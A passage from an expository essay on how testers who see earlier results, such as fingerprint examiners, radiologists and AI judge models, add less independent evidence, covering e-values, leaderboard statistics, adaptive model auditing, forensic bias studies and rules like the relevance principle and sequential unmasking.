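If the model is faulty, the average product is 0.030 × 21.0 + 0.054 × 1.04 + …, which is exactly 1. A faulty model reaches a product of 20 with probability 3%, within the limit of 5%. A developer who wants the 5% guarantee will release only models in the first row. A developer who starts from even odds and needs 93.75% confidence will also release those in the fourth row, where she is 93.9% confident. The guarantee and the release decision need different thresholds because the guarantee doesn't depend on how common faults are or how bad a mistake would be.

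The requirement fails if a later report depends on an earlier result and the e-value ignores this. Suppose B's tester copies A's verdict, but the developer still gives B's pass its blind value of 7/3. A faulty model then gets a product of 21 by passing both tests 10% of the time, about twice the permitted rate. If the developer doesn't know how the tests depend on each other, she can average their e-values instead of multiplying them. The average is always an e-value, but it is much weaker evidence, only 5.7 for two passes from A and B.

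*Safe Testing* (2019) uses the term *optional continuation* for letting earlier outcomes influence whether to run more tests. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) notes that one can multiply e-values from trials that test the same null hypothesis against different alternatives. Designers of clinical trials already had methods for changing a trial partway through, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) argues that these methods are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values.

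### Leaderboards and benchmark scores

AI leaderboards rank language models by their average scores on a benchmark, and their operators often add new runs and publish the updated ranking. The scores vary from run to run because models choose their words partly at random. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, though only three closely matched models changed places.

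The method accumulates evidence for each claim that one model is better than another, and leaves a pair unranked until the evidence is strong enough. It limits the probability of ever making a false claim about any pair to 5%, no matter how often the operator checks the results. In simulations with repeated checking, three methods designed for a single check exceeded that limit. Despite this caution, the new method ranked 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K after only two runs.

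The guarantee requires independent runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds may not be independent if they share a cache. The operator must also decide in advance which questions to treat as independent of each other, rather than try several groupings and keep the one that ranks the most pairs.

Even a valid ranking applies only to the questions in the benchmark, which matters when developers use the same benchmark to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each of which would answer 70% of all questions of this kind correctly, and tests them on the same 400 questions. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 74% on average. The chosen version should score about 70% on 400 new questions.

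Running the winner on the old questions again wouldn't reveal the problem, because part of its advantage may come from questions that happen to suit it, and it would do well on those again. The second score isn't valid evidence given the first, so one can't multiply the two. Reporting all 20 scores would let a reader correct for the selection. If the developer has also changed the model to do better on those particular questions, reporting the scores doesn't help, and she needs new questions.

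### Auditors that choose their next probe

An automated auditor such as Petri chooses each probe based on earlier answers. Because it looks for failures, its failure count doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues propose that it instead test the claim that the model meets a minimum standard in every group of cases that makes up at least, say, 5% of its use. The auditor chooses a group that looks weak, draws a case from it at random and bets that the model will get it wrong.

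Suppose the standard is 83% correct answers and the auditor bets on a true rate of 63%. A wrong answer then multiplies the evidence against the model by 0.37/0.17 = 2.18, and a right one multiplies it by 0.63/0.83 = 0.76. If the model meets the standard in every group, the evidence won't grow on average, whichever groups the auditor chooses. Four wrong answers in a row raise it from 1 to 22, enough to report a failure with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

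Zhou and colleagues tried the approach on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditor did not know the categories but learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the adaptive method detected that the model fell short more often than sampling plans fixed in advance did. In separate simulations, an auditor that knew from the start where the model was weak needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

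Showing that a model has passed is harder. An auditor may find nothing because the model is sound or because the auditor is poor at searching. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a separate claim, that the auditor will have found a failing group by the end of an agreed budget of probes. Evidence against this claim means the model has passed this audit. They prove that any test that limits false passes to 5% has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass before the budget runs out. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed models that had a failing group. A pass is evidence that the model meets the standard everywhere only if the auditor would eventually have found any failing group.

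The method also doesn't count some failures that developers want an auditor like Petri to find. A model that behaves badly in one contrived scenario may still meet the standard in every group that makes up 5% of its use, so a single alarming transcript can't refute the claim. To count rarer failures, the auditor must test a stricter claim. Before seeing the model's answers, it must define which scenarios the claim covers and what failure rate is acceptable.

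## Experiments on people and AI judges who see earlier results

A report's value to a decision-maker depends on how much its tester relied on earlier results. The calculations so far have assumed a figure for this reliance, which researchers have tried to measure in fingerprint examiners, doctors and AI judges. Nearly all the experiments test whether an earlier result changes the tester's report, and some also test whether the report becomes more accurate. Very few test whether someone who already has the earlier result ends up better or worse informed, which is the question behind the criminalist's paradox.

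### Fingerprints compared after a DNA result

Stevenage and Bennett (2017), in *A biased opinion*, trained 48 students to compare fingerprints, using slides based on interviews with 12 professional examiners. Each student then judged 72 pairs of prints, half of which matched. An invented DNA result for the same murder case appeared above each pair: "match", "no match" or "inconclusive". The three results were equally common for matching and non-matching pairs, so a "match" or "no match" result was right only half the time. Half the students could look at the prints for as long as they liked, and the rest saw each pair for two seconds. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 288.

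| Viewing time | DNA result | Correct on matching pairs | Correct on non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | match | 254 | 209 |
| Unlimited | inconclusive | 258 | 233 |
| Unlimited | no match | 245 | 236 |
| Two seconds | match | 240 | 186 |
| Two seconds | inconclusive | 237 | 185 |
| Two seconds | no match | 214 | 231 |

With unlimited time, students were right 85% of the time when the DNA result was true, 85% when it was inconclusive and 79% when it was misleading. With two seconds, the figures were 82%, 73% and 69%. Compared with an inconclusive result, a true one helped only the students struggling with the two-second limit, but a misleading one made both groups less accurate.

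The hurried students gained almost entirely from "no match" DNA results. Students in both groups said "match" too often, and when the DNA was inconclusive, the hurried ones wrongly matched 103 of the 288 non-matching pairs. A "no match" result reduced this to 57 and raised the number of true matches they missed from 51 to 74, so they made fewer mistakes overall. Yet "no match" results were wrong as often as they were right, so they held no information about the prints. They seem to have helped by making overeager students more cautious. A tester can therefore become more accurate after seeing an earlier result without learning anything from it.

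Stevenage and Bennett analyzed only the students' own reports, but their counts also allow a rough estimate of how much evidence those reports would add for a court that already had the DNA result. With unlimited time and a DNA match, students said "match" for 254 matching pairs and 79 non-matching ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. When the DNA was inconclusive, the counts were 258 and 55, a ratio of 4.7. A "no match" report favored different fingers by a ratio of 5.5 after a DNA "no match" and 7.8 after an inconclusive result. A report that agreed with the DNA was therefore weaker evidence than the same report made after an inconclusive result.

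The hurried students lost less: a "match" from them had a ratio of 2.4 after a DNA match and 2.3 after an inconclusive result. When they reported a match despite a DNA "no match", the ratio was 3.8, so their dissent deserved extra weight, like that of the careful tester described earlier.

If real DNA results were right 90% of the time and students reacted to them in the same way, knowing the DNA result would reduce the average weight of evidence that a report from a student with unlimited time adds in favor of the truth from 1.27 to 0.97. For hurried students, the weight would rise from 0.49 to 0.58. Neither group shows the criminalist's paradox, because the unhurried students' reports would become less useful to the court and slightly less accurate, while the hurried students' reports would improve in both respects.

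These are rough estimates from 24 students in each group. Professional examiners are considerably more accurate than students with 20 minutes of training, and they look at the prints for longer than two seconds before deciding a real case.

### Professional examiners and their colleagues' decisions

Experiments with professionals are usually much smaller. In 2006, Dror and Charlton gave each of six fingerprint experts eight pairs of prints that the expert had judged before. For four of the pairs, they also said that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, whichever contradicted the expert's earlier decision. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the experts changed 17% of these judgments, or about 4 out of 24. But *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* points out that examiners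 also change their decisions without biasing information, so the confessions and alibis may not explain all four changes.

Several studies that Stevenage and Bennett summarize concern *verification*, where a second examiner checks the first one's decision. One is the experiment mentioned earlier in which four of five examiners changed their conclusion. Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had previously called a match, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. In effect, they told the examiners that an earlier match was known to be wrong, which is stronger than a colleague's opinion.

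Langenburg (2009) asked six experts to check examiners' decisions when they knew both the decision and who had made it. They caught all nine false matches but repeated all six errors in which the first examiner had missed a true match. The study comes close to measuring a combined assessment because it shows which mistakes would survive both steps. But six missed matches are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the prints may have been so difficult that a blind checker would have missed those matches too.

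A larger experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim in the same year did include blind checkers. Each of 43 experts and 86 novices checked six decisions. A third of the participants didn't know the original decision, a third heard that it came from trained examiners, and a third heard that it came from internationally recognized experts. Knowing the decision substantially affected the novices. It also affected the experts, who answered "inconclusive" much more often when the first examiner had done so. The comparison covers only the second examiner's report, so it doesn't show how accurate the two examiners were together.

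The earlier result can also come from a computer. When police search a fingerprint database, the software returns a list of candidates with the most similar prints first. Dror and colleagues (2012) found that 23 experts made more false identifications among candidates near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. A high rank is usually some evidence of a match, so it can be reasonable for an expert to consider it. However, an investigator who knows the rank and then hears that an expert has confirmed the match may count the rank twice, because it may also have influenced the expert.

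Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko, who both worked at the Innocence Project, systematically reviewed 29 studies of cognitive bias in forensic science. The Innocence Project (2019) summarizes the review on its website. They judged two of the studies too flawed to be useful evidence. Eleven of the 29 were about fingerprints, and 13 other fields had one to three studies each. Among studies of professionals or trainees, details about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of the 11 that tested this, and knowing a previous decision influenced conclusions in all 4 that tested it.

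Four out of four is good evidence that colleagues' opinions can influence examiners. It doesn't show how large the influence is, or how often it leads to a mistake in casework, where the first decision is usually right. Small studies that find an effect may also be easier to publish than those that don't. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions*, warn that methodological flaws and unrealistic test conditions limit how far the findings apply to everyday forensic work.

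A later experiment tested whether skill protects people from being swayed by another person's verdict. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) recruited 195 people online and showed them 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor, filmed to look like security footage. After each video, participants saw a face and decided whether it belonged to the same person. Before some decisions, they read that a "super-recognizer", someone with an exceptional memory for faces, had found a match or ruled one out.

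When the face did belong to the person in the video, a statement that it matched made participants more accurate, faster and more confident. Participants who scored higher on a face recognition test were no less influenced, although only one scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer. The increase in confidence matters to a decision-maker who weighs testimony by the witness's confidence, because some of that confidence comes from the super-recognizer, whose verdict the decision-maker may also hear separately.

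Curley, Breese and colleagues also describe research by Dowsett and Burton in which people working in pairs did better at comparing faces than people working alone, partly because the weaker member adopted the stronger member's answer. Copying can help the copier, but comparing pairs with individuals doesn't test whether combining two separate answers afterwards would have done as well.

### Doctors who know the patient's history

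Results from medical research are more favorable to informed testers. Loy and Irwig's 2004 review covered 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests twice, once with clinical information about the patient and once without. Overall, the information made their readings more accurate, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any study. The benefit was smaller in studies that used real patient information than in those that used made-up information.

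Clinical information can improve a radiologist's report in two ways. It may help the radiologist see more, for instance by showing where on the scan the pain is. It may also tip an unclear case toward whatever disease the history suggests, without revealing anything new in the scan. The report then becomes more accurate only because it uses facts that the treating doctor already has. Comparing the accuracy of reports written with and without the information doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, researchers would have to give the treating doctor the history along with a report written either with or without it, and compare the resulting diagnoses. The gains that Loy and Irwig found are therefore in the accuracy of the report by itself, and may not improve the treating doctor's diagnosis.

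Breast screening comes closer to the missing comparison, because two radiologists often read each mammogram and the screening program acts on both opinions. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) studied a Dutch program that alternated between showing the second radiologist the first one's decision and withholding it, over tens of thousands of mammograms. The program as a whole detected a larger share of cancers when it withheld the decision, but it also called back more women for further tests.

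Deference alone could produce both differences. Suppose each radiologist detects 70% of cancers and wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, their errors are independent, and the program calls back every woman either of them flags. If neither sees the other's decision, the program detects 91% of cancers and calls back 5.9% of healthy women. If the second radiologist instead repeats the first one's decision in a random half of cases, it detects 80.5% and calls back 4.5%. Whether the extra cancers detected justify the extra callbacks depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. But deference also hides disagreements that a program could have used to send doubtful cases to a third radiologist.

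### An AI judge that sees an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the anchoring experiment described at the start, in which a note with an irrelevant earlier score lowered most judges' ratings. They compared three versions of each prompt: one with no information about earlier attempts, one that called the text a revision, and one that called it a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They ran each version 100 times at each of four randomness settings, on 20 texts and eight models. Of these 192,000 attempts, 185,271 gave a usable score.

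Scores fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by an average of 0.71 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Its acceptance rate, the share of scores that reached the pass mark of 4, fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14. For two of the Llama models, the note had no clear effect on acceptance. Averaged over the eight models, scores fell by 0.34 points for answers to factual questions but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

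A judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should give a lower rating after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full note, and changing the earlier score in the note made almost no difference. The presence of the note, rather than the score in it, seems to have caused most of the fall. On a summary of relativity, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27.

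Kapetanovic and colleagues used this summary to test two remedies. When they told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores and revision notes, its ratings barely depended on the particular earlier score, but the note still lowered them by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. When they told it to reason step by step, the note lowered its ratings by 0.63 points. An evaluator who checked only whether higher earlier scores led to higher ratings would have wrongly concluded that telling the model to ignore them had worked.

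Because the earlier scores were random, the experiment can't show whether seeing accurate scores would make the ratings better or worse. In a real system, a text that has failed once may well be worse than average, so a slightly lower rating could be justified.

An experiment with real data has the same limitation, though its figures come closer to an answer. A company's compliance system had sorted 441 messaging campaigns into three categories, one of which was prohibited content. People had also labeled the campaigns, and the system's original classifier agreed with the human label for only 219. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify all 441 again.

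| Original label | Cases | GPT-4.1 right with no earlier label | GPT-4.1 right after seeing a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 222 | 48 | 25 |
| Right | 219 | 167 | 150 |

For the first group, GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's actual wrong label. Seeing it cut the number of corrections from 48 to 25, a fall of 48%. For the second group, Kapetanovic and colleagues replaced the right label with a wrong one chosen at random. GPT-4.1 switched to that wrong label for 17 (10.2%) of the 167 campaigns it had classified correctly.

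The instruction to ignore earlier results worked better here than on the summary. In the second group, GPT-4.1 was right in 74.4% of cases with or without the wrong label, although the data don't rule out a true loss of a few percentage points. In the first group, it still made fewer corrections after seeing the wrong label, 22.5% compared with 29.7% without it. Step-by-step reasoning raised corrections to 36.9% without an earlier label, but the wrong label reduced them to 22.5%.

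In normal use, GPT-4.1 would see the classifier's real label, which was right about half the time. Without earlier labels, GPT-4.1 was right in 48 cases where the classifier's label was wrong and 167 where it was right, or 215 in total. With the real labels, it would be right in 25 of the cases where the label was wrong, so it would need to be right in 190 of the others to break even. That means raising its accuracy on those other cases from 76% to 87%. Nobody measured its accuracy after seeing a right label, but it could easily reach 87% if it tends to repeat whatever label it sees. Showing it the earlier labels may therefore improve GPT-4.1's own accuracy, even though they block almost half of its corrections.

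This wouldn't make GPT-4.1 a good check on the classifier. The company already has the classifier's labels and needs a second opinion mainly on the 222 that are wrong. GPT-4.1 made 146 of the same mistakes without seeing those labels, because the two models tend to get the same messages wrong, and 181 after seeing them.

### When other models' opinions are visible

Groups of AI models sometimes discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer, and the judge that grades the answer may also see the discussion. The discussion can then change the grade by changing the answer or by changing how the judge grades the same answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these two effects.

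Four small open-weight models answered 500 questions from each of three public benchmarks. Each model answered first alone, then again after seeing the opinions of six invented people. The six either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six opinions and once with them.

The answering model is also an informed tester, since it can revise its first answer after seeing other people's. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average probability that an answer supported the chosen wrong claim was 14% when a model simply answered again. This rose to 33% after the model saw six wrong opinions and fell to 9% after it saw six correct ones. Giving one of the six people a title such as "team leader" increased the effect of wrong opinions from 26% to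 40%.

Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong opinions mislead a model more than correct ones help it, but this depends on the measure. Few answers supported the chosen wrong claim when the model saw no opinions, so correct opinions could do little to reduce that number. On TruthfulQA, they also used an automatic score for how likely an answer is to be true in general. Correct opinions raised this score from 80% to 91%, while wrong ones lowered it to 71%, so correct opinions helped slightly more than wrong ones hurt.

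Guerra and colleagues isolated the effect on the judge by comparing the two ratings given to the same answer. They summarized each judge's reaction in one number, γ. Seeing six correct opinions multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by e^γ, and seeing six wrong ones divides those odds by e^γ.

| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | Odds of a higher rating after six correct opinions |
|---|---|---|
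| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | multiplied by 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | almost unchanged |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | multiplied by 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | multiplied by 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | multiplied by 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | multiplied by 0.72 |

The values for the two GPT models come from separate calculations, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable with the others. The judges' reactions also vary with the questions. Qwen hardly reacted on TruthfulQA, but its γ was +0.26 and +0.46 on the other two benchmarks.

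When an evaluator measures how much good or bad advice affects a group of models, using Mistral as the judge will make the effect look bigger than it is, and using Gemma will make it look smaller. Averaging the judges' results could hide both distortions without removing them, because the average depends on which judges the evaluator included.

A positive γ doesn't mean that a judge's ratings have become more accurate. Mistral raises its ratings when the opinions are correct, but some of the answers it rates will still be wrong because they don't match those opinions. The model behind γ doesn't include whether an answer agrees with the six people, so it can't distinguish a judge that follows them from one that reacts to them in another way.

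Judges did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the additional information was known to be true. Guerra and colleagues had the four open-weight judges rate each benchmark's correct answer and one wrong answer. Without seeing the correct answer in the prompt, the judges gave 73% of the correct answers a 4 or 5, and the average ratings of correct and wrong answers were 1.6 points apart. When the prompt included the correct answer, these figures rose to 97.5% and 3.3 points. This made the task easier, because the judge only had to compare two answers, but it is a clear case where extra information improves a report.

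### Why the results differ between fields

Medical researchers mostly find that earlier information makes reports more accurate, while forensic and AI researchers mostly find harm. This may be partly because the studies used different kinds of information. Many of the studies in Loy and Irwig's review gave readers real clinical details, which usually point to the correct answer. The students saw DNA results that were wrong half the time, and the AI judges saw random scores or wrong labels. These designs make influence easy to detect, because a tester who follows a wrong result makes a visible mistake. They aren't meant to measure how accurate testers would be with earlier results of normal quality.

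If a true earlier result raises a tester's accuracy by g and a misleading one lowers it by l, seeing earlier results improves accuracy on average when the share of those results that are true exceeds l/(g + l). The table applies this formula to the experiments that report the necessary figures.

| Tester | Effect of a true result | Effect of a misleading result | Share that must be true for reports to improve |
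|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unlimited time | −0.2 points | −6.4 points | never improve |
| Students, two seconds | +8.5 points | −3.8 points | 31% |
| Answering models on TruthfulQA | +10.9 points | −9.2 points | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 on campaign labels | not measured | −10.4 points | unknown |

For the models on TruthfulQA, accuracy is the automatic truth score. The calculation assumes that testers would react the same way if earlier results were right more often, but people and models could learn to trust a good source more. It also leaves out sampling error. Even so, hurried students and the answering models would probably benefit from seeing results that were right 90% of the time, while unhurried students, who already did fairly well, would not.

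The difficulty of the judgment also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment with 27 students, Dror and colleagues found that emotional details of a crime increased "match" decisions only when the prints were hard to judge. Testers who can't decide from their own reading would benefit most from a reliable earlier result, but are also most likely to repeat a wrong one.

Blind testers may also miss evidence. The Open University's *CSI* describes a case in which examiners overlooked blood samples that turned out to be integral, and researchers concluded from it that too little context may do more harm than too much. A single case can't establish that, but experiments with ready-made pairs of prints don't measure the risk of missing evidence, since someone else has already chosen what the tester should look at.

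All the figures in the last table concern the tester's own report. Of the studies described here, only the Dutch screening program compared the joint performance of blind testers with that of informed testers, but it used a fixed rule to combine two opinions. None of the forensic experiments gave jurors both results, told some that the second examiner had known the first result, and checked whether they adjusted for it.

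AI judges would be easier to study this way, because a researcher can have the same model read the same text with and without an earlier result, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt. The judges tested so far are not the most capable ones, and neither experiment included Claude Opus 5.5, which did very well on the artificial problem with dependent reports. Guerra and colleagues have paired ratings for tens of thousands of answers and have published their code and materials. Researchers could use such pairs to test whether an evaluator who has read the six opinions learns less about the answer from a judge's informed rating than from its blind rating.

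## Rules for what each tester should see and report

Laboratories have to decide what to show their testers before anyone has run those experiments. Forensic scientists have argued about this at length, mostly about a rule that an American advisory body proposed in 2015.

### The relevance principle

The US National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, took the view that forensic scientists should rely only on task-relevant information when they analyze evidence. Gebharter and Sikorski call this the *relevance principle* and base a formula for it on the Commission's technical appendix. Let H be the hypothesis the examiner is testing, such as "the suspect left this print", and let E be the evidence she has to analyze, such as the features of the print. She may use a further piece of information I only if

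P(E | H, I) ≠ P(E | H) or P(E | not H, I) ≠ P(E | not H)

I must change how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a print from a crime scene has a break in one ridge, and the suspect's print has no such break. If the suspect left the print, the probability of a break might be 2% on smooth glass but 30% on rough wood. If someone else left it, the probability might be 60% on either surface. Learning that the surface was wood changes the probability of a break if the suspect left the print, so the examiner may use that information. The likelihood ratio of the break rises from 1/30 on glass to 1/2 on wood, so the break is much weaker evidence against the suspect being the source.

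A DNA match also makes the print more likely to resemble the suspect's, but only by making it more likely that he left the print. Once we suppose either that he left it or that someone else did, we learn nothing more about its ridges from the DNA match. Neither probability in the formula changes, so the examiner must not use the DNA result.

The formula tests for conditional independence. In the running example, A's verdict and B's reading are conditionally independent, so B's tester may not use A's verdict. In the version where the two tests share a cause of failure, she may use it, because her reading is right 72% of the time if A was right and 50% of the time if A was wrong.

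Whether this does harm depends on what she reports. If both tests favor "no fault", she can report that her reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.50, or 1.44, given A's result. The developer can multiply this by A's ratio of 9 and will correctly be about 93% confident that the model is sound. If she instead reports the probability of a fault given everything she knows, the developer may count A's result twice. So a laboratory needs rules for both what testers see and what they report.

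### Six causal structures

Gebharter and Sikorski tested the formula on a simple chain of causes, in which the suspect's guilt affects whether he left the print, which in turn affects what the print looks like. A further piece of information can be connected to this chain in six basic ways. In each case, two judges hear both the information and the examiner's conclusion. One judge treats them as independent evidence of guilt, and the other knows how they are connected.

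| Further information | Its place in the chain | Does the formula allow it? | If the examiner uses it, does the first judge count it twice? | Does the second judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's motive | cause of guilt | no | yes | yes |
| DNA from other traces on the weapon | effect of guilt | no | yes | yes |
| The suspect's visit to the scene on another day | cause of his leaving the print | no | yes | yes |
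| Another expert's analysis of the same print | effect of who left the print | no | yes | no |
| Contamination of the sample | cause of the sample's features | yes | yes | no |
| An effect of the evidence itself | effect of the sample's features | yes | yes | no |

For the first judge, the formula fails in the last two rows because it lets the examiner use information that the judge will count again. For example, a DNA analyst may already have lowered her confidence because someone contaminated the sample. If the defense then tells the court about the contamination, the judge counts it again by lowering his own confidence in her result. Gebharter and Sikorski mention the trial of O. J. Simpson, whose lawyers successfully attacked the DNA evidence on the ground of contamination. They couldn't find a realistic example for the last row.

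For the second judge, the formula is too strict in the fourth row because it keeps the examiner from using an analysis that the judge would not count twice. It can also be too lax in a more complicated case, where someone may have framed the suspect by leaving his belongings at the crime scene. The formula lets the examiner use this possibility because it makes investigators more likely to find the belongings there even if the suspect never visited. But the possibility is also directly relevant to his guilt, so even the second judge would count it twice.

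Gebharter and Sikorski propose a replacement rule for each judge. If the judge doesn't know the causal structure, the examiner should use only further information that the judge won't have. If the judge does know it, the examiner may use a piece of information when the judge would learn nothing more about guilt from it once she knew whether H was true, or when she would learn nothing more about guilt from finding out whether H was true once she had the information.

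The first replacement is simple, but it forces the DNA analyst to ignore contamination whenever the judge will hear about it, even though she can allow for it better than the judge can. It also works only with a single examiner. Suppose the developer never sees A's verdict, but the testers of B and C both do. The rule lets both of them copy it. Their two reports then give the developer no more evidence than A's verdict alone, but a developer who takes them for independent tests will count that verdict twice. The rule would even let an examiner use a confession that the court had excluded from the trial.

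The second replacement treats the examiner's conclusion as a known fact. The judge could ignore a second analysis of the print if she knew for certain who left it, but she has only a fallible report. With tests A and B, A's verdict adds nothing once we know whether the model is faulty, so the rule lets B's tester use that verdict. But the developer doesn't know whether the model is faulty. If B's tester doesn't see A's verdict and the developer ignores it, she will be 70% confident after two passes, when she could have been 95.5% confident. If B's tester copies A's verdict, B adds nothing, as before.

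Gebharter and Sikorski prefer the second rule where judges can apply it. They think a short course in causal reasoning would be enough training, since it is usually obvious how the evidence in a court case is connected. But participants in the experiment with the two crash investigators did little better than guessing when the reports conflicted, which gives some reason for doubt.

### Two narrower requirements of total evidence

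In their 2025 article, Sikorski and Gebharter narrowed the requirement of total evidence so that a fingerprint examiner no longer has to use the DNA result. They give two versions, and in both, a procedure for testing a hypothesis should use the fullest available evidence whenever this changes the outcome. One version limits this to evidence the procedure can take as input, and the other to evidence that is task-relevant for the procedure.

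They build on an observation by the philosopher Clark Glymour about computer programs that search data for causes. One program uses only the sample size and the covariances, which measure how pairs of variables vary together. It returns a set of causal diagrams that fit the data equally well. Other programs also use the shape of the data's distribution and can narrow the set to a single diagram. So what counts as "all the evidence" differs between programs. Similarly, a fingerprint comparison uses the features of two prints and the conditions under which they were left, while a meta-analysis uses the results of earlier studies.

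Sikorski and Gebharter admit that their versions are hard to apply to procedures with no settled input, such as interviews and case studies. Many AI evaluations have the same problem. A judge model accepts any text, so the first version would require it to read every earlier score that fits in its prompt, which is the original requirement again. To avoid this, evaluators have to interpret "can take as input" as "was designed to take as input" and write the design down.

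The second version has a problem with an automated auditor like Petri, which chooses each probe based on earlier answers. Those answers therefore change how probable the next transcript is, whether or not the model is faulty, so every earlier answer is task-relevant under the formula. The evaluator can solve this by taking the probe as given and estimating only how probable the model's response to it is. The auditor then sees all the earlier results, while the judge sees only the transcript it has to score.

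The two versions can also conflict when a procedure has a fixed input. If A and B share a cause of failure, A's verdict is task-relevant for B, so the second version requires B's tester to use it. But if B's scoring form has no place for A's verdict, the first version excludes it. Sikorski and Gebharter leave open which version is better in which cases.

### The dispute over blinding

Some researchers doubt that examiners need rules like these. In *An inconvenient truth*, Curley, Munro and Lages (2020) objected that most researchers had assumed rather than shown that irrelevant context makes examiners less accurate. They thought it might sometimes make examiners more accurate. They also criticized the research for its small samples and for consistently failing to hide the purpose of studies from participants. Of the 21 studies of practitioners in Cooper and Meterko's review, 13 had fewer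 than 25 participants.

Kukucka (2020), in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones*, answered that the review had found a critical failure of this kind in only one of its 29 studies. He added that sample sizes had grown over time and that several studies had mixed test cases into examiners' ordinary work. Curley and colleagues had also misdescribed the participants in one of his studies, which they corrected in *Corrigendum to "An inconvenient truth"* (2020).

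His main objection was that an examiner who uses irrelevant information misleads the court about the grounds for her conclusion, which "destroys the independent probative value" of her judgment even if she is right. "Destroys" is too strong, because a tester who copies in 60% of cases still adds some evidence, as did the students who compared fingerprints after seeing a DNA result. But he is right that a gain in the examiner's accuracy doesn't show that the court is better informed.

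The same group had already had a similar exchange about an earlier review. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, wrote that the group had misunderstood task relevance, and that the Commission's definition clearly separates helpful from unhelpful context. In their *Reply*, they denied that the distinction is so clear. An examiner can rarely calculate how probable a print's features would be if somebody else had left it. The Commission itself accepted that a fact may be task-relevant when investigators collect evidence but not when an examiner analyzes it. Forensic scientists also disagree in practice. In one survey, 20% to 30% would review a suspect's confession. The survey shows that many examiners don't follow the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is unclear.

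The *Reply* contains two further arguments. The first is that context can serve as a "sanity check". A result that conflicts with everything else in the case may lead an examiner to discover that someone mixed up the samples. This is a good reason to show her the context eventually, but she can make the check after recording her conclusion.

The second is that courts could deal with the criminalist's paradox by teaching jurors that a confession and a fingerprint report may not be independent. This could reduce double counting but, as with the tester who copied A, it can't recover a reading nobody recorded.

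The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Curley and colleagues agree that the paradox is an important argument, and they do not recommend that examiners use task-irrelevant information before there is more research.

Kaye (2015), in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, argues that we also need blinding to find out how good a test is. One study compared examiners' judgments of hairs under a microscope with DNA tests of the same hairs. The judgments seemed to have some value, but the examiners had known other facts about the cases, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from examining the hairs. Lie detector tests raise the same problem if the examiner's impression of the person affects how she reads the chart. Similarly, if test B's tester always copied test A's result, a study of B would only measure A's accuracy.

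Kaye also argues that the examiner should explain how strong the scientific evidence is and leave the conclusion about who left the trace to the judge or jury. In Germany, however, a forensic expert is part of the court rather than a witness, as Hahn, Courts and colleagues (2023) explain in *Authors' response*. There is usually only one expert, and no lawyer cross-examines her, so she must point out the uncertainties herself. The court always asks what her likelihood ratio means, and she must answer with an opinion.

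Their letter is about software for interpreting DNA, not about blinding. Hahn and colleagues write that the court makes the final assessment and may reject the expert's opinion. So even if their letter implies that a German expert should read the whole case file, as a doctor would, the court still has to combine her report with the other evidence, and it can still count something twice. They mention another German principle, that a second expert who receives the same facts should reach the same conclusion. A court can check this only if it knows which facts the first expert had.

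### Linear sequential unmasking

Kaye noticed that the Commission had not said what to do about information that is task-relevant but also likely to bias the examiner. For example, a fingerprint examiner needs the suspect's print to make a comparison, but if she looks at it first, she may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Sequential unmasking*, which Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, handles this by giving the examiner each piece of information only when she needs it. *Linear sequential unmasking* also limits how far she can revise her earlier work. The following procedure for fingerprints combines it with a blind second examination.

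1. A case manager reads the file and holds back what the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession or a DNA result. This prevents her from borrowing from other evidence, which would lead the court to count it twice.
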